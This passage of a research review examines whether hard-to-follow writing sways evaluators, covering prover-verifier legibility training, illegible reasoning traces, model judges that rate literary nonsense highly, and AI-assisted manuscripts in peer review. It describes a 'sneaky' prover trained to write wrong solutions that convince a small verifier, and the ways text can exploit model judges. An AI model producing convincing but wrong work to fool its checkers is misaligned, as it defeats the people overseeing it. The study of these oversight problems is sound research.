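The extra errors do not show an obscurity effect, because Kirchner and colleagues report overall accuracy, which does not separate wrongly approved solutions from wrongly rejected ones. Suppose one contractor approves every solution they cannot follow and another rejects every one. If half of those solutions are correct, both contractors judge 50% of them correctly, although only the first gives credit for obscurity. Kirchner and colleagues also did not ask anyone how capable the model seemed.

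### A game between a prover and a small verifier

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to restore legibility with a *prover-verifier game*, a training method that Anil and colleagues had introduced in 2021. The *prover* is a large model that writes solutions. The *verifier* is a small model that scores how likely each solution is to be correct, and it stands in for a human checker. Its training had used roughly a thousandth of the prover's computing power. The game runs as follows:

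1. The prover writes solutions to problems with known answers. Some of the solutions are wrong by accident.
2. The verifier learns from these examples to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as the reward models in RLHF.
3. The prover now plays one of two roles, which the researchers assign at random. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. Both roles belong to a single model with different instructions.
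4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples and start another round, with both models reset to their original state.

The verifier's training examples in each round include the tricks that fooled it in the previous round, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones.

The reward that worked best depends on $V'$, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the problem in the same role:

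$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

In an invented example, a helpful prover writes four solutions, which the verifier scores 3, 2, 0 and −1. The average of all four scores is 1. If the top-scoring solution is wrong and the rest are right, the rewards are −2, 1, −1 and −1. The top-scoring solution earns the lowest reward because it is wrong but convincing. The last two are right, but they also earn negative rewards because they did not convince the verifier.

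OpenAI's examples show how the sneaky prover's mistakes changed. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the sneaky prover set out the correct steps but claimed that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was correct, but it had multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made the father 75. A reader can catch the first mistake by checking one line, but has to compare the solution with the problem to catch the second. In a pilot study, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. Only ten people took part, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result.

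### What legibility cost

People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly with each round. By the end, they checked its work about as well as they had checked the original model's.

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the two accuracies as 60% and 80%. OpenAI says the game kept half of the improvement from training for correctness, which implies that the original model solved about 40%.

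| Model | Problems solved | How well people could check its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | About 40% (implied) | Well |
| Trained for correctness alone | 80% | Nearly twice as many errors |
| Trained in the game | 60% | About as well as before training |

The reward may explain part of the legibility tax, since the prover gets none for a correct solution that the verifier fails to recognise. Another cause, according to Kirchner and colleagues, is that their prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, so pressure to write clearly also restricted how it could reason.

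The method depends on the size gap between the prover and the verifier. Results were similar when the verifier was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured in computing power. When the verifier was as large as the prover, solutions remained hard to read. When it was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable, and one solution to the problem about Shawna's father opened with sentences about defining "some useful concepts" before answering 385. The prover was being trained to get high scores from that verifier, so the padding may well have scored highly. If so, this is the closest the experiment came to an obscurity effect, though the evaluator was a tiny language model, not a person.

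The researchers also tried a version without roles, in which they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, much as in RLHF. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool over the rounds, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. This result comes from the same flawed pilot, so it is weak evidence that the prover needs a reward for being right as well as convincing.

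### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could turn its working into a clear explanation. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a *solver* for correctness alone, then used a prover-verifier game to train a *translator*. The translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and it has to keep the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

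On 1,024 school maths problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%, so translating the solutions lost almost no accuracy. A model that Kim and Lee trained in the ordinary game got only 22.3%. That comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of its poor score. They used small models that were already old, the largest being Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

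Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but did not test them on human checkers, so it is still unclear whether they help people. Their measure of faithfulness also covers only the final answer, so a translation could count as faithful even if it replaced the solver's reasoning with a different argument for the same answer. A reader who wants to know whether the answer is right could still use that argument, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on where it came from. But the argument would not show how the solver reached its answer, which a reader might need to know to find out whether it cheated.

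Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) looked for the same trade-off between accuracy and legibility in models that nobody had trained for the purpose. For *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, they collected 84,396 *reasoning traces*, the working that a model writes before its answer, from 12 open models. They gave two much weaker models steadily longer opening portions of each trace and recorded how often the weaker models solved the problem. A trace that skips steps gives a weak model less to build on.

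More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces (the correlation was −0.39, or −0.37 after adjusting for length). GPT-OSS-120B solved the most problems (81%) but ranked eleventh of the 12 models for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking, however, wrote the most helpful traces and was among the three most accurate models. Its traces were long and repetitive, so they might tire a human reader even though they helped a small model.

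Roytburg and colleagues also scored the traces with publicly available reward models, and found that the scores did not track how much a trace helped a weaker reader. A developer who selected traces by those scores would be selecting neither for nor against legibility.

### How hard AI prose is to read

School maths solutions are an unusual kind of writing, and the models in those experiments are old. In October 2026, Clark, Martin and Mahowald published a broader study of recent models, *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* They collected 120 casual conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 school essays from up to 14 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K2.5, and counted features that earlier research had linked to slow or difficult reading:

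| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Rare word combinations | "papercut people" |
| Related words that are far apart | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you…" |
| Relative clauses without "that" | "the job you hate" |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" |
| Nouns used as verbs | "calendar it" |
| Things doing what people or animals do | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" |

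To find out whether the models use such features more than people do, the researchers compared the conversations with film and television subtitles, the coding sessions with posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and the essays with 2,934 highly rated essays by American school students. All nine larger models used more rare word combinations than people did, and more often paired lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living subject. Most also put related words further apart, strung more nouns together and, in conversation, left out "that" more often.

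The findings that hold for all nine models are based only on the essays, because the researchers had no human figures for those two features in conversation or coding. School students probably write more plainly than adult professionals, so some of the gap may come from comparing the models with students.

In a second comparison, which avoids this problem, Clark and colleagues used software to translate each sentence into Japanese and back into English. This *round-trip translation* keeps roughly the same meaning but changes the wording, usually to more common phrases. If a feature becomes rarer after the round trip, the model could have expressed the same content without it. Almost all of the larger models' text lost rare word combinations, and most of it lost nouns used as verbs and inanimate subjects with lively verbs. The text of small Llama models changed little, which suggests that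 translation software doesn't simplify all text in this way. Among three versions of the small Olmo model, the change was smallest in the untuned version, larger in the one that follows instructions, and largest in the one trained to reason.

Newer models' writing is not always harder to read. Across seven measures of difficulty in three kinds of text, Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons. In eight of the 21, the two models' 95% intervals did not overlap.

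Clark and colleagues measured features of the text but had nobody read it, answer questions about it or rate it. Their study therefore cannot show how much harder these features make AI text to understand, or whether they raise or lower people's opinion of the model.

### A penalty for length

The researchers suspect that models pick up this style when developers train them on mathematics and code. In that training, a program checks the answer, so no reader has to understand the text, and length limits favour compact wording. The researchers could not retrain a leading model to test this, so they ran a small-scale experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model.

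The model had to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. It earned a point for a correct sentence and lost a small amount, $\lambda$, for every token it used. Each event had two acceptable wordings, which in most cases differed in length, such as "the book that the professor wrote" and "the book the professor wrote". In some runs, the researchers added a second penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from the original model's habits. If training finds the best trade-off, the model's preference for the short wording follows from the formula

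$$\log \frac{P(\text{short})}{P(\text{long})} = \log \frac{P_0(\text{short})}{P_0(\text{long})} + \frac{\lambda \Delta}{\beta}$$

where $P_0$ is the original model's probability and $\Delta$ is the number of tokens that the short wording saves. With the highest length penalty in the experiment, $\lambda = 0.1$, and $\beta = 0.04$, saving a single token adds 2.5, which multiplies the odds by about 12. A model that originally chose the short wording half the time would end up choosing it 92% of the time.

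Without the second penalty, every length penalty the researchers tried made the model drop "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions it was trained on, whereas people keep or drop the word depending on the context. The model also dropped it in similar phrases that had not appeared in training, such as "sure the door was locked". Of the four unrelated constructions tested, only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only without the second penalty.

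"The book the professor wrote" is easy to understand, so the experiment supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't show that it produces text people cannot follow. Compression cannot be the whole explanation, because Kirchner and colleagues' model had no length penalty and its solutions became unreadable as they grew longer. When the reward doesn't account for whether people can follow the text, the text can become too dense or too rambling.

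### Reasoning that people cannot interpret

The reasoning that models write before they answer is especially likely to become harder to check, because developers train it largely on whether the final answer is right. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1 with summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, and short traces that an algorithm built from the relevant facts. They trained four small models on each kind. Three of the four models were most accurate when trained on R1's traces, while the algorithm's traces were among the least useful for training.

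A hundred people then rated the traces, 25 for each kind, and their ratings put the kinds in nearly the reverse order. R1's traces scored 3.46 out of 5 for whether raters could follow each step without confusion, while the algorithm's scored 4.84. Raters also found R1's traces far more mentally demanding (4.65 against 2.31).

Two of the questions are close to measures of quality. People gave R1's traces 3.33 for having no major gaps, compared with 4.72 for the algorithm's, and 3.34 for agreeing with the facts, compared with 4.84. If confusing reasoning had impressed them, R1's ratings should have been higher. However, R1's traces may have had more gaps, and nobody rated the ability of the model that wrote them.

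People in another study, *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), complained that long traces were repetitive and poorly organised. Several could not connect premises with conclusions when a model corrected itself or changed direction. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes dividing reasoning into self-contained steps that users can trace and correct one at a time.

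A readable reasoning trace can still be invalid. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained models on school maths with some of the reasoning tokens shuffled. These models were almost as accurate as those trained on clean reasoning, although none of their traces passed verification. The paper cautions that a model may still reason usefully internally while writing an invalid trace. An evaluator who sees a good answer below muddled reasoning therefore cannot assume that the written reasoning contains the insight that produced the answer.

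*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported that R1 and some other models mixed nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning before giving coherent answers. Cutting the reasoning off where it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%. This suggested that the illegible text helped the models reach correct answers, but that claim has not held up well.

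In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the R1 part of the experiment using a different company's servers. GPT-4o graded the traces for illegibility, as in the original.

| | Original servers | Different servers |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Highly illegible traces (7 or more) | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

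The original paper's author accepted that a faulty installation had probably contaminated the R1 results, but maintained that models might still make some use of illegible reasoning. R1 got 78% of answers wrong on the questions where the original traces were most garbled, compared with 48% on the same questions on the other servers. A reader who assumed the garbled text was reasoning too advanced to follow would have mistaken a malfunction for competence.

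### Preferring one format and checking better with another

Most of these studies measured how hard the output was to follow or check, not which output people preferred. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) measured both. The researchers had GPT-5 solve 27 problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge and present its reasoning in six formats. Some formats set out a plan or split the problem into smaller ones, and another worked through it step by step. The researchers kept only problems the model had solved correctly in every format, so differences in accuracy could not affect the comparison. They then planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 reasoning traces.

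The 50 participants preferred the formats with plans and smaller problems, but were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. They also marked correct reasoning as wrong more often in the formats they preferred, and tended to trust those formats without being willing to check them.

A developer who trained a model on those preferences would get output that people like more and check less well. An obscurity effect would have the same result, but the cause here seems to be different. A plan with headings looks easier to follow than a block of reasoning, so people may have preferred it because it seemed clear.

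## Language models that rate nonsense highly as judges

Developers increasingly use other language models for ratings like these because human evaluation is slow and expensive. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) lists the uses of a model judge's verdicts: evaluating outputs, comparing systems, ranking models and generating preference data for training. Training on that data can pass the judge's preferences on to later models. *What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues showing that model-generated preferences can replace human feedback in RLHF.

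Training can turn a slight preference in the judge into a strong habit in the model. Suppose that a judge compares pairs of equally good answers and picks the more obscure one 60% of the time. (The numbers are invented.) A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on those verdicts will score obscure answers higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. RLHF usually includes the same kind of penalty for drift, $\beta$, as Clark and colleagues' experiment, so the best trade-off has a similar formula:

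$$\log \frac{P(\text{obscure})}{P(\text{clear})} = \log \frac{P_0(\text{obscure})}{P_0(\text{clear})} + \frac{0.41}{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of an obscure answer rise about 58-fold, so a model that used to give one 2% of the time would end up giving one 54% of the time. Human raters with the same preference would have the same effect, but a model judge can label far more pairs, and the model it helps train may become the next judge.

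### A man in the rain

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested whether OpenAI's models would praise nonsense that sounded literary. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a report by the news agency AFP published in The Star, describes the experiment. Heilig started with three short, plain sentences in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. He asked the models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10 and repeated the tests many times.

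The most extreme versions meant almost nothing. One began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and ended with photons whispering prayers. It no longer mentioned the man, the street or the rain, but it included blood from the first category, a fluorescent hum that would suit the second and cryptography from the third.

The models consistently rated the nonsense higher. Heilig published a first experiment of this kind in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, and had tested later versions up to GPT-5.4 by March 2026. The AFP report gives no individual scores, so it doesn't show how much higher the nonsense scored. The finding may not hold for models OpenAI released after GPT-5.4.

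Switching on the models' reasoning features did not remove the preference. Working through a sentence before scoring it gives a model a chance to notice that the sentence is meaningless, but it can also lead the model to produce an interpretation. A model asked to score a sentence about haemorrhaging and cryptographic hashes can easily write a paragraph on the body in the age of surveillance, then credit the author with the idea, as Sperber's trusting readers do.

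Heilig's starting text makes it hard to tell whether the high ratings are an obscurity effect, though they look like one. The text is three flat sentences about a man in the rain, poor enough as literature that almost any richer version might deserve a higher score. The added words also have literary or intellectual associations, even when they make no sense together. To separate the effect of vocabulary from that of obscurity, the models would have to rate coherent sentences built from the same categories of words, such as one about blood running into a gutter under a humming streetlight. If those scored as well as the nonsense, the models would be rewarding the words and overlooking the lack of meaning, whereas a higher score for the nonsense would mean they were rewarding obscurity.

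Heilig also added nonsense to an argument that he asked the models to evaluate. This test is closer to Eriksson's equation, also an irrelevant addition to a serious text, and to what model judges do in practice. The nonsense changed the models' responses, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. An evaluator that mistook obscurity for depth should have shifted in only one direction, so the mixed result suggests that nonsense makes a model's verdict less predictable.

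After publishing the August experiment, Heilig noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had seen his work and modified the chatbot to recognise them. The phrases were public by then, so the model could also have found them on the web or learned them from its training data. In either case, a model that recognises a phrase may give it a lower rating but still rate the style highly, so new phrases are needed to test whether it still does.

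### Whether people would do any better

Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, who was not involved in the research, told AFP that the effect shows how an AI's rational judgment can be "short circuited". But Shevlin doubted that humans are very different, and expected almost any form of intelligence to have biases and blind spots.

The evidence from people partly supports him. Pennycook and colleagues' participants found random nonsense more profound than plain facts, just as GPT ranked Heilig's nonsense above the man in the rain, but they ranked clear maxims above both. In poetry, readers seem to prefer plainer writing. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) describes an experiment in which raters preferred poems by language models to poems by people because the models' poems were more straightforward and accessible. To settle the matter,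 someone would have to give Heilig's sentences to human readers, ideally including some who read modernist poetry, and ask them for the same score out of 10.

Even if people and language models rated nonsense equally highly, the models would probably be easier to exploit. Eriksson's readers varied so much that many preferred the abstract without the equation, and an author could not know in advance which kind of reader would judge the work. A phrase that raises the score from one copy of a model will probably raise it from every other copy, so an author can test phrases on the model in private and submit the text that scores best. Shevlin similarly warns that processes with little human oversight are "ripe for exploitation", and gives the example of journals that use language models to review submissions.

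Some evidence suggests that models are also easier to sway by argument than people are. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, summarises a study in which language models acting as voters were more easily persuaded than human participants. Smaller models could compete effectively with larger ones at persuading.

### Vocabulary, voice and famous names

One result from Moëll's experiments with DeepSeek R1 seems to contradict Heilig's. Moëll first had the model sort 30 texts into six levels, from novels by Toni Morrison and Virginia Woolf down to anonymous forum posts, and score their quality out of 10. R1 gave the literary texts between 8 and 10 and news writing only about 6, although the news articles were the hardest to read by the standard formulas. Their Flesch–Kincaid score corresponded to about twelve years of schooling, against seven for the literary passages. If difficult language raised R1's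 scores, the news articles should have done well.

Moëll then weakened one feature at a time in five well-known literary passages. Replacing the vocabulary with simpler words lowered a passage's score by only 0.41 points on average over five runs. Replacing the author's voice with a generic one lowered it by 2.3 points, and simplifying the structure lowered it by 2.8. All the changes together lowered it by 5.6. The drops varied widely between authors. Replacing the voice lowered the score by 5.7 points for Woolf and 0.4 for George Orwell.

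The two sets of results are compatible. Moëll replaced words while trying to keep the meaning, whereas Heilig kept adding words until the text lost its meaning. A model could rate a good sentence the same with or without long words and still fail to detect that a sentence is meaningless. Moëll and Heilig also tested different companies' models.

R1's scores may have depended little on vocabulary partly because the literary texts were famous. In its reasoning, R1 named the author or the work for four of the five texts. Those four averaged 9.5, while the one it did not name, by James Baldwin, scored 8. A famous passage is often still recognisable when its words are simplified, so its reputation could have kept its score high. To test this, Moëll wrote imitations of the five authors on new subjects. They averaged 7.8 over the repeated runs, compared with 9.3 for the originals. Moëll warns that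 the imitations were also worse writing, so the gap cannot be used to measure how much fame raises a score.

Labels offer a cleaner test because the text can stay the same. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) compared how people and models judged literary texts labelled as human or AI work. Both favoured the texts labelled as human, and the models were more biased than the people. The same feature could even count in a text's favour under one label and against it under the other. Model judges therefore seem to use an authority heuristic too, although here they treated human writers as the authority.

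Moëll's study also gives a reason to be careful with judges' explanations of their scores. In its reasoning, R1 praised vocabulary, but its scores hardly changed when Moëll simplified the vocabulary. A judge that praises a text for its depth or rigour may have based its score on something else.

### The same work before people and models

Researchers in Poland compared a model judge with a panel of experts. The country's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts, and candidates for membership take a test of 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to analyse a case in writing. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 exam to GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model. All three had access to a search system that retrieved relevant law. The team had tuned this system on five earlier exams, with satisfactory results.

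The models did well enough on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part. The official committee's assessments often differed from the model judge's. Karp and colleagues found that the models invented material, cited legal provisions incorrectly and made weak arguments.

A paragraph can cite the wrong article of the procurement law and still be clear, so these faults are harder to check than to follow. Karp and colleagues report that the judge receives a reference answer to compare with the candidate's, which makes its disagreement with the committee more troubling. The study covers one exam and models that companies have since replaced several times, so it is better evidence that fluent legal prose can lead a model judge to disagree with experts than evidence of how often this happens today.

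On data-science reports, people gave more weight to presentation than model judges did. In the 500 pairs that both users and model judges compared for *DSArena*, the users chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often than the judges did on average, and the one with more pages 11.3% more often. The judges more often favoured reports produced with more tool calls (such as running a piece of code) and more generated files. In their explanations, they stressed validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions. The users' most common reason was that a report was "more complete".

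The model judges may have looked past the charts to the substance, since a model can read every table in a long report while a user skims. But the number of tool calls is also a surface feature, and a system may make forty calls because its code keeps crashing. The doubts that Moëll's results raise also apply to the judges' stated reasons. The users had submitted their own questions and data and knew what they wanted to find out. Because the tasks had no answer key, the comparison shows that people and models have different preferences, but not whose are more accurate.

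Any errors the judges made in these two comparisons involved work that at least looked competent. Neither study varied how hard the work was to follow. Heilig's study is therefore still the most direct test of whether model judges reward obscurity, but it concerns literature.

### A better verdict inside the judge

A judge model that gives a wrong verdict may still contain the information needed for a right one. Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for this information with a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Activations are the internal numbers a model computes while processing text. Their hardest test was the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, which pairs each answer with a worse one that looks better on the surface. They showed each pair to 50 open models in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second answer, and compared the verdicts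 with human labels.

| Method | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Judges' verdicts, averaged over both orders | 0.456 |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| Probe reading the judges' activations | 0.846 |
| The same probe, with surface features removed | 0.686 |
| Control probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.507 |

Random guessing would have scored 0.5, so the judges did worse than chance. They did much better on LLMBar's easy pairs, where the median judge scored 0.89. The probe's 0.846 needs careful interpretation because, as the second row shows, the better answer on this benchmark is usually the shorter one, and a probe could score well by learning only to prefer shorter answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of nine surface features, including length and position, before training the probe. It then scored 0.686, still agreeing with people more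 often than the judges had.

They also edited the activations of 41 judges partway through the computation. This changed the final verdicts, and it let them find and switch off the internal pathways that carry the preferences for length and position. The experiments show that the information the probe finds is present and that editing activations can change the outcome, but they do not show that a judge ordinarily uses that information.

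Probing the judge's activations helped most where surface features were misleading. On pairs from Arena, the probe agreed with human votes 63.1% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the judge's verdicts, a gain that barely justifies the effort. When judges scored single answers against a rubric, the probe had no advantage. Where it works, developers can use it to flag doubtful verdicts and produce better training labels.

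Nobody has reported trying this on Heilig's sentences, and outsiders cannot read the activations of OpenAI's closed models. Nonsense should be a convenient case, because whoever writes it knows which sentences are meaningless and can label them for the probe. Advanced proofs are much harder, because the probe learns from human labels, and if the labelers cannot tell a deep argument from an empty one, it will learn to reproduce their mistakes.

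## Journal editors and hard-to-read AI-assisted manuscripts

Journal editors and peer reviewers are supposed to be able to tell a deep argument from an empty one. Since late 2022, they have had to judge a growing number of manuscripts written partly or wholly with AI, which tend to use longer words than other manuscripts. In two large sets of records, the hardest to read of these manuscripts did worse than the rest. This is the strongest evidence from outside the laboratory against a general obscurity effect, in which hard-to-read writing impresses evaluators.

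### A sign of merit that reversed

For *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) dating from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities).

The researchers detected AI assistance from word frequencies. They took abstracts from before 2023 as samples of human writing, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and recorded which words became more or less common. An algorithm then estimated how closely each later abstract's vocabulary resembled the rewrites, and the researchers counted a paper as AI-assisted if the estimate passed a threshold. The method misses papers whose authors heavily edited the AI's text, and it cannot detect AI used for the research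 but not the writing.

To measure complexity, they reversed the sign of the Flesch Reading Ease score:

$$\text{reading ease} = 206.8 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Word length strongly affects this score. If an author replaces five short words in every hundred with synonyms that are two syllables longer, such as "utilize" for "use", reading ease falls by about 8.5 points. Adding about eight words to each sentence would have the same effect.

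This part of the study covers 264,125 manuscripts from 2023 onwards. The researchers checked whether each preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to have been published this way if no AI assistance was detected, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. AI-assisted papers were also more complex on average. The same reversal appeared when the researchers measured only syllables per word, only promotional language, or only clauses such as "revealing a new mechanism".

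The June 2024 cut-off means many good papers count as unpublished, because a preprint from May 2024 had only weeks to get published, while one from January 2023 had almost 18 months. The reversal remained when the researchers controlled for the month and the field. They also repeated the analysis on all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR, a machine-learning conference that makes its reviews public even for papers it rejects. Instead of publication, they used the scores from about 28,000 referee reports. Scores again rose with complexity among papers without AI assistance and fell with it among AI-assisted papers.

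Kusumegi and colleagues' explanation is that complex prose is no longer a rough sign of careful work, because a language model can produce it with almost no effort. That explains why complexity might stop being informative, but not why it should count against a paper. For a full reversal, authors with weaker papers must rely on AI more heavily, or reviewers must dislike the prose it produces. The first is plausible, since AI-assisted abstracts are more complex on average and the most complex ones may be those in which AI did most of the writing. If so, the reversal is a real case of the pattern in the earlier Bayes example, where shallow work is harder to understand than deep work.

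The study measures merit by what reviewers decided, so it cannot show whether they were right. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI language "often disguises weak scientific contributions", but their only evidence of weakness is that reviewers marked the papers down or the papers remained unpublished. If the papers were weak, the language did not fool reviewers on average. The same data would also appear if reviewers were unfairly rejecting good papers because of their long words. Approval does not prove merit either, so the fact that reviewers have passed an AI-derived physics paper does not settle whether it is correct.

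### Easier versions of the same paper

The positive link among papers without AI assistance could be an obscurity effect, with difficult prose impressing the reviewers, or it could arise because researchers with stronger results tend to need more technical terms. Older citation studies have the same ambiguity. Most of the ones Kousha and Thelwall (2026) review in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* found that papers with harder abstracts received more citations.

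*Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023) reports an experiment that separates the writing from the research. Its results are evidence against a link between complexity and merit, although Kusumegi and colleagues cite it as support for one. Professional editors spent about six hours on each of 30 papers by economics PhD students, making it easier to read without changing the content. Thirty economists, all with PhDs, each judged five papers in the original version and five others in the edited version. They did not know that anyone had edited the papers, and only six guessed that the study was about writing.

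The economists rated the edited papers 0.4 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. They estimated a 59% chance that they would accept the original papers for a conference, and the figure was 8.4 percentage points higher for the edited versions. They spent a median of only four and a half minutes on each paper, so the preference for clear writing does not depend on a careful reading. But the editors also corrected mistakes and reorganised introductions, and the introductions became only slightly easier to read as measured by a readability formula, dropping from a US school grade level of 15.3 to 14.7. The experiment therefore shows that better writing raises experts' opinion of the research, but not how much of the gain comes from shorter words and sentences.

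Armstrong found the opposite in 1980, when management professors gave lower marks to simplified conclusions. Feld and colleagues used more papers, employed professional editors and showed readers the whole paper. They also suggest that attitudes to plain writing have changed since then.

### What happened at one journal

Preprint archives do not record journals' decisions, but the editors of *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, have those records for their own submissions. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. They scored the abstracts with Pangram, a commercial AI detector whose results range from 0% for human writing to 100% for AI writing.

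Submissions rose by 42% after the release of ChatGPT. The average abstract's reading ease was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than in January 2021. Heavily AI-written submissions account for nearly all of both changes, according to the editors. The outcomes for papers submitted after ChatGPT's release were as follows:

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise | Average reading ease (standard deviations) |
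|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 0.04 |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | −0.33 |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | −0.61 |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | −1.27 |

Papers are usually invited for revision before they are published, so the most heavily AI-written papers had little chance of getting into the journal. Their 3.2% invitation rate may rise a little, since 46 of them had received neither a rejection nor an invitation and were presumably still under review. Among reviewed papers with a decision, editors invited revisions for 15% of the most heavily AI-written group and 23% of the least.

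The editors write that rejection without review is nearly 30 percentage points more common once the AI score passes 30%. Their counts show a gap of 19 points (62% against 43%), and the larger figure fits only papers scoring above 70%. Light use of AI did not visibly hurt a paper's chances of being reviewed. Papers scoring 15–30% had harder-to-read abstracts than those below 15%, but the editors rejected slightly fewer of them without review.

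Difficult wording explains only a small part of the pattern. Among papers with the same AI score, those with abstracts one standard deviation easier to read were 2 to 3 percentage points less likely to be rejected without review. The top and bottom bands differ by 1.3 standard deviations in reading ease, which would account for 3 or 4 of the 26 percentage points between their rejection rates. The editors must have objected mainly to something else that goes with AI writing.

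Gartenberg and colleagues also compared submissions by the same author. In that comparison, the link between AI use and rejection was no longer statistically significant, so it may largely reflect which authors use AI heavily, though authors may also turn to AI for their weaker papers. Authors still did worse with their harder-to-read abstracts. This is better evidence against an obscurity effect than the overall rejection rates, because weaker researchers writing harder prose can't explain it.

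### Weak papers or a recognisable style

Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors judged these papers on quality, probably without noticing that AI had written them. That may have been true in 2023, but it is harder to believe in 2026. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, Munger (2026), a journal editor and reviewer, reports receiving three largely or substantially AI-written papers to review in two months and claims to recognise such papers on sight. An editor who spots the style and expects poor work is applying the authority heuristic against AI, and this could hide an obscurity effect in readers who don't recognise the style.

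In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) used a similar word-frequency method to detect AI use in ICLR papers and reviews from 2024 and 2025. Reviewers writing without AI gave AI-assisted papers an average rating of 4.15, compared with 5.12 for other papers. They marked the AI-assisted papers down by about as much for soundness (2.23 against 2.59) as for presentation (2.30 against 2.61), which suggests they were not objecting to the style alone, although a bad impression of the writing may have affected how they judged the content.

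These reviewers also reported slightly more confidence in their judgments of AI-assisted papers (3.85 versus 3.66). Reviewers who could not follow the papers should have been less confident, so the low scores probably came from reviewers who believed they had understood them. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how reviewers would treat a paper they could not follow.

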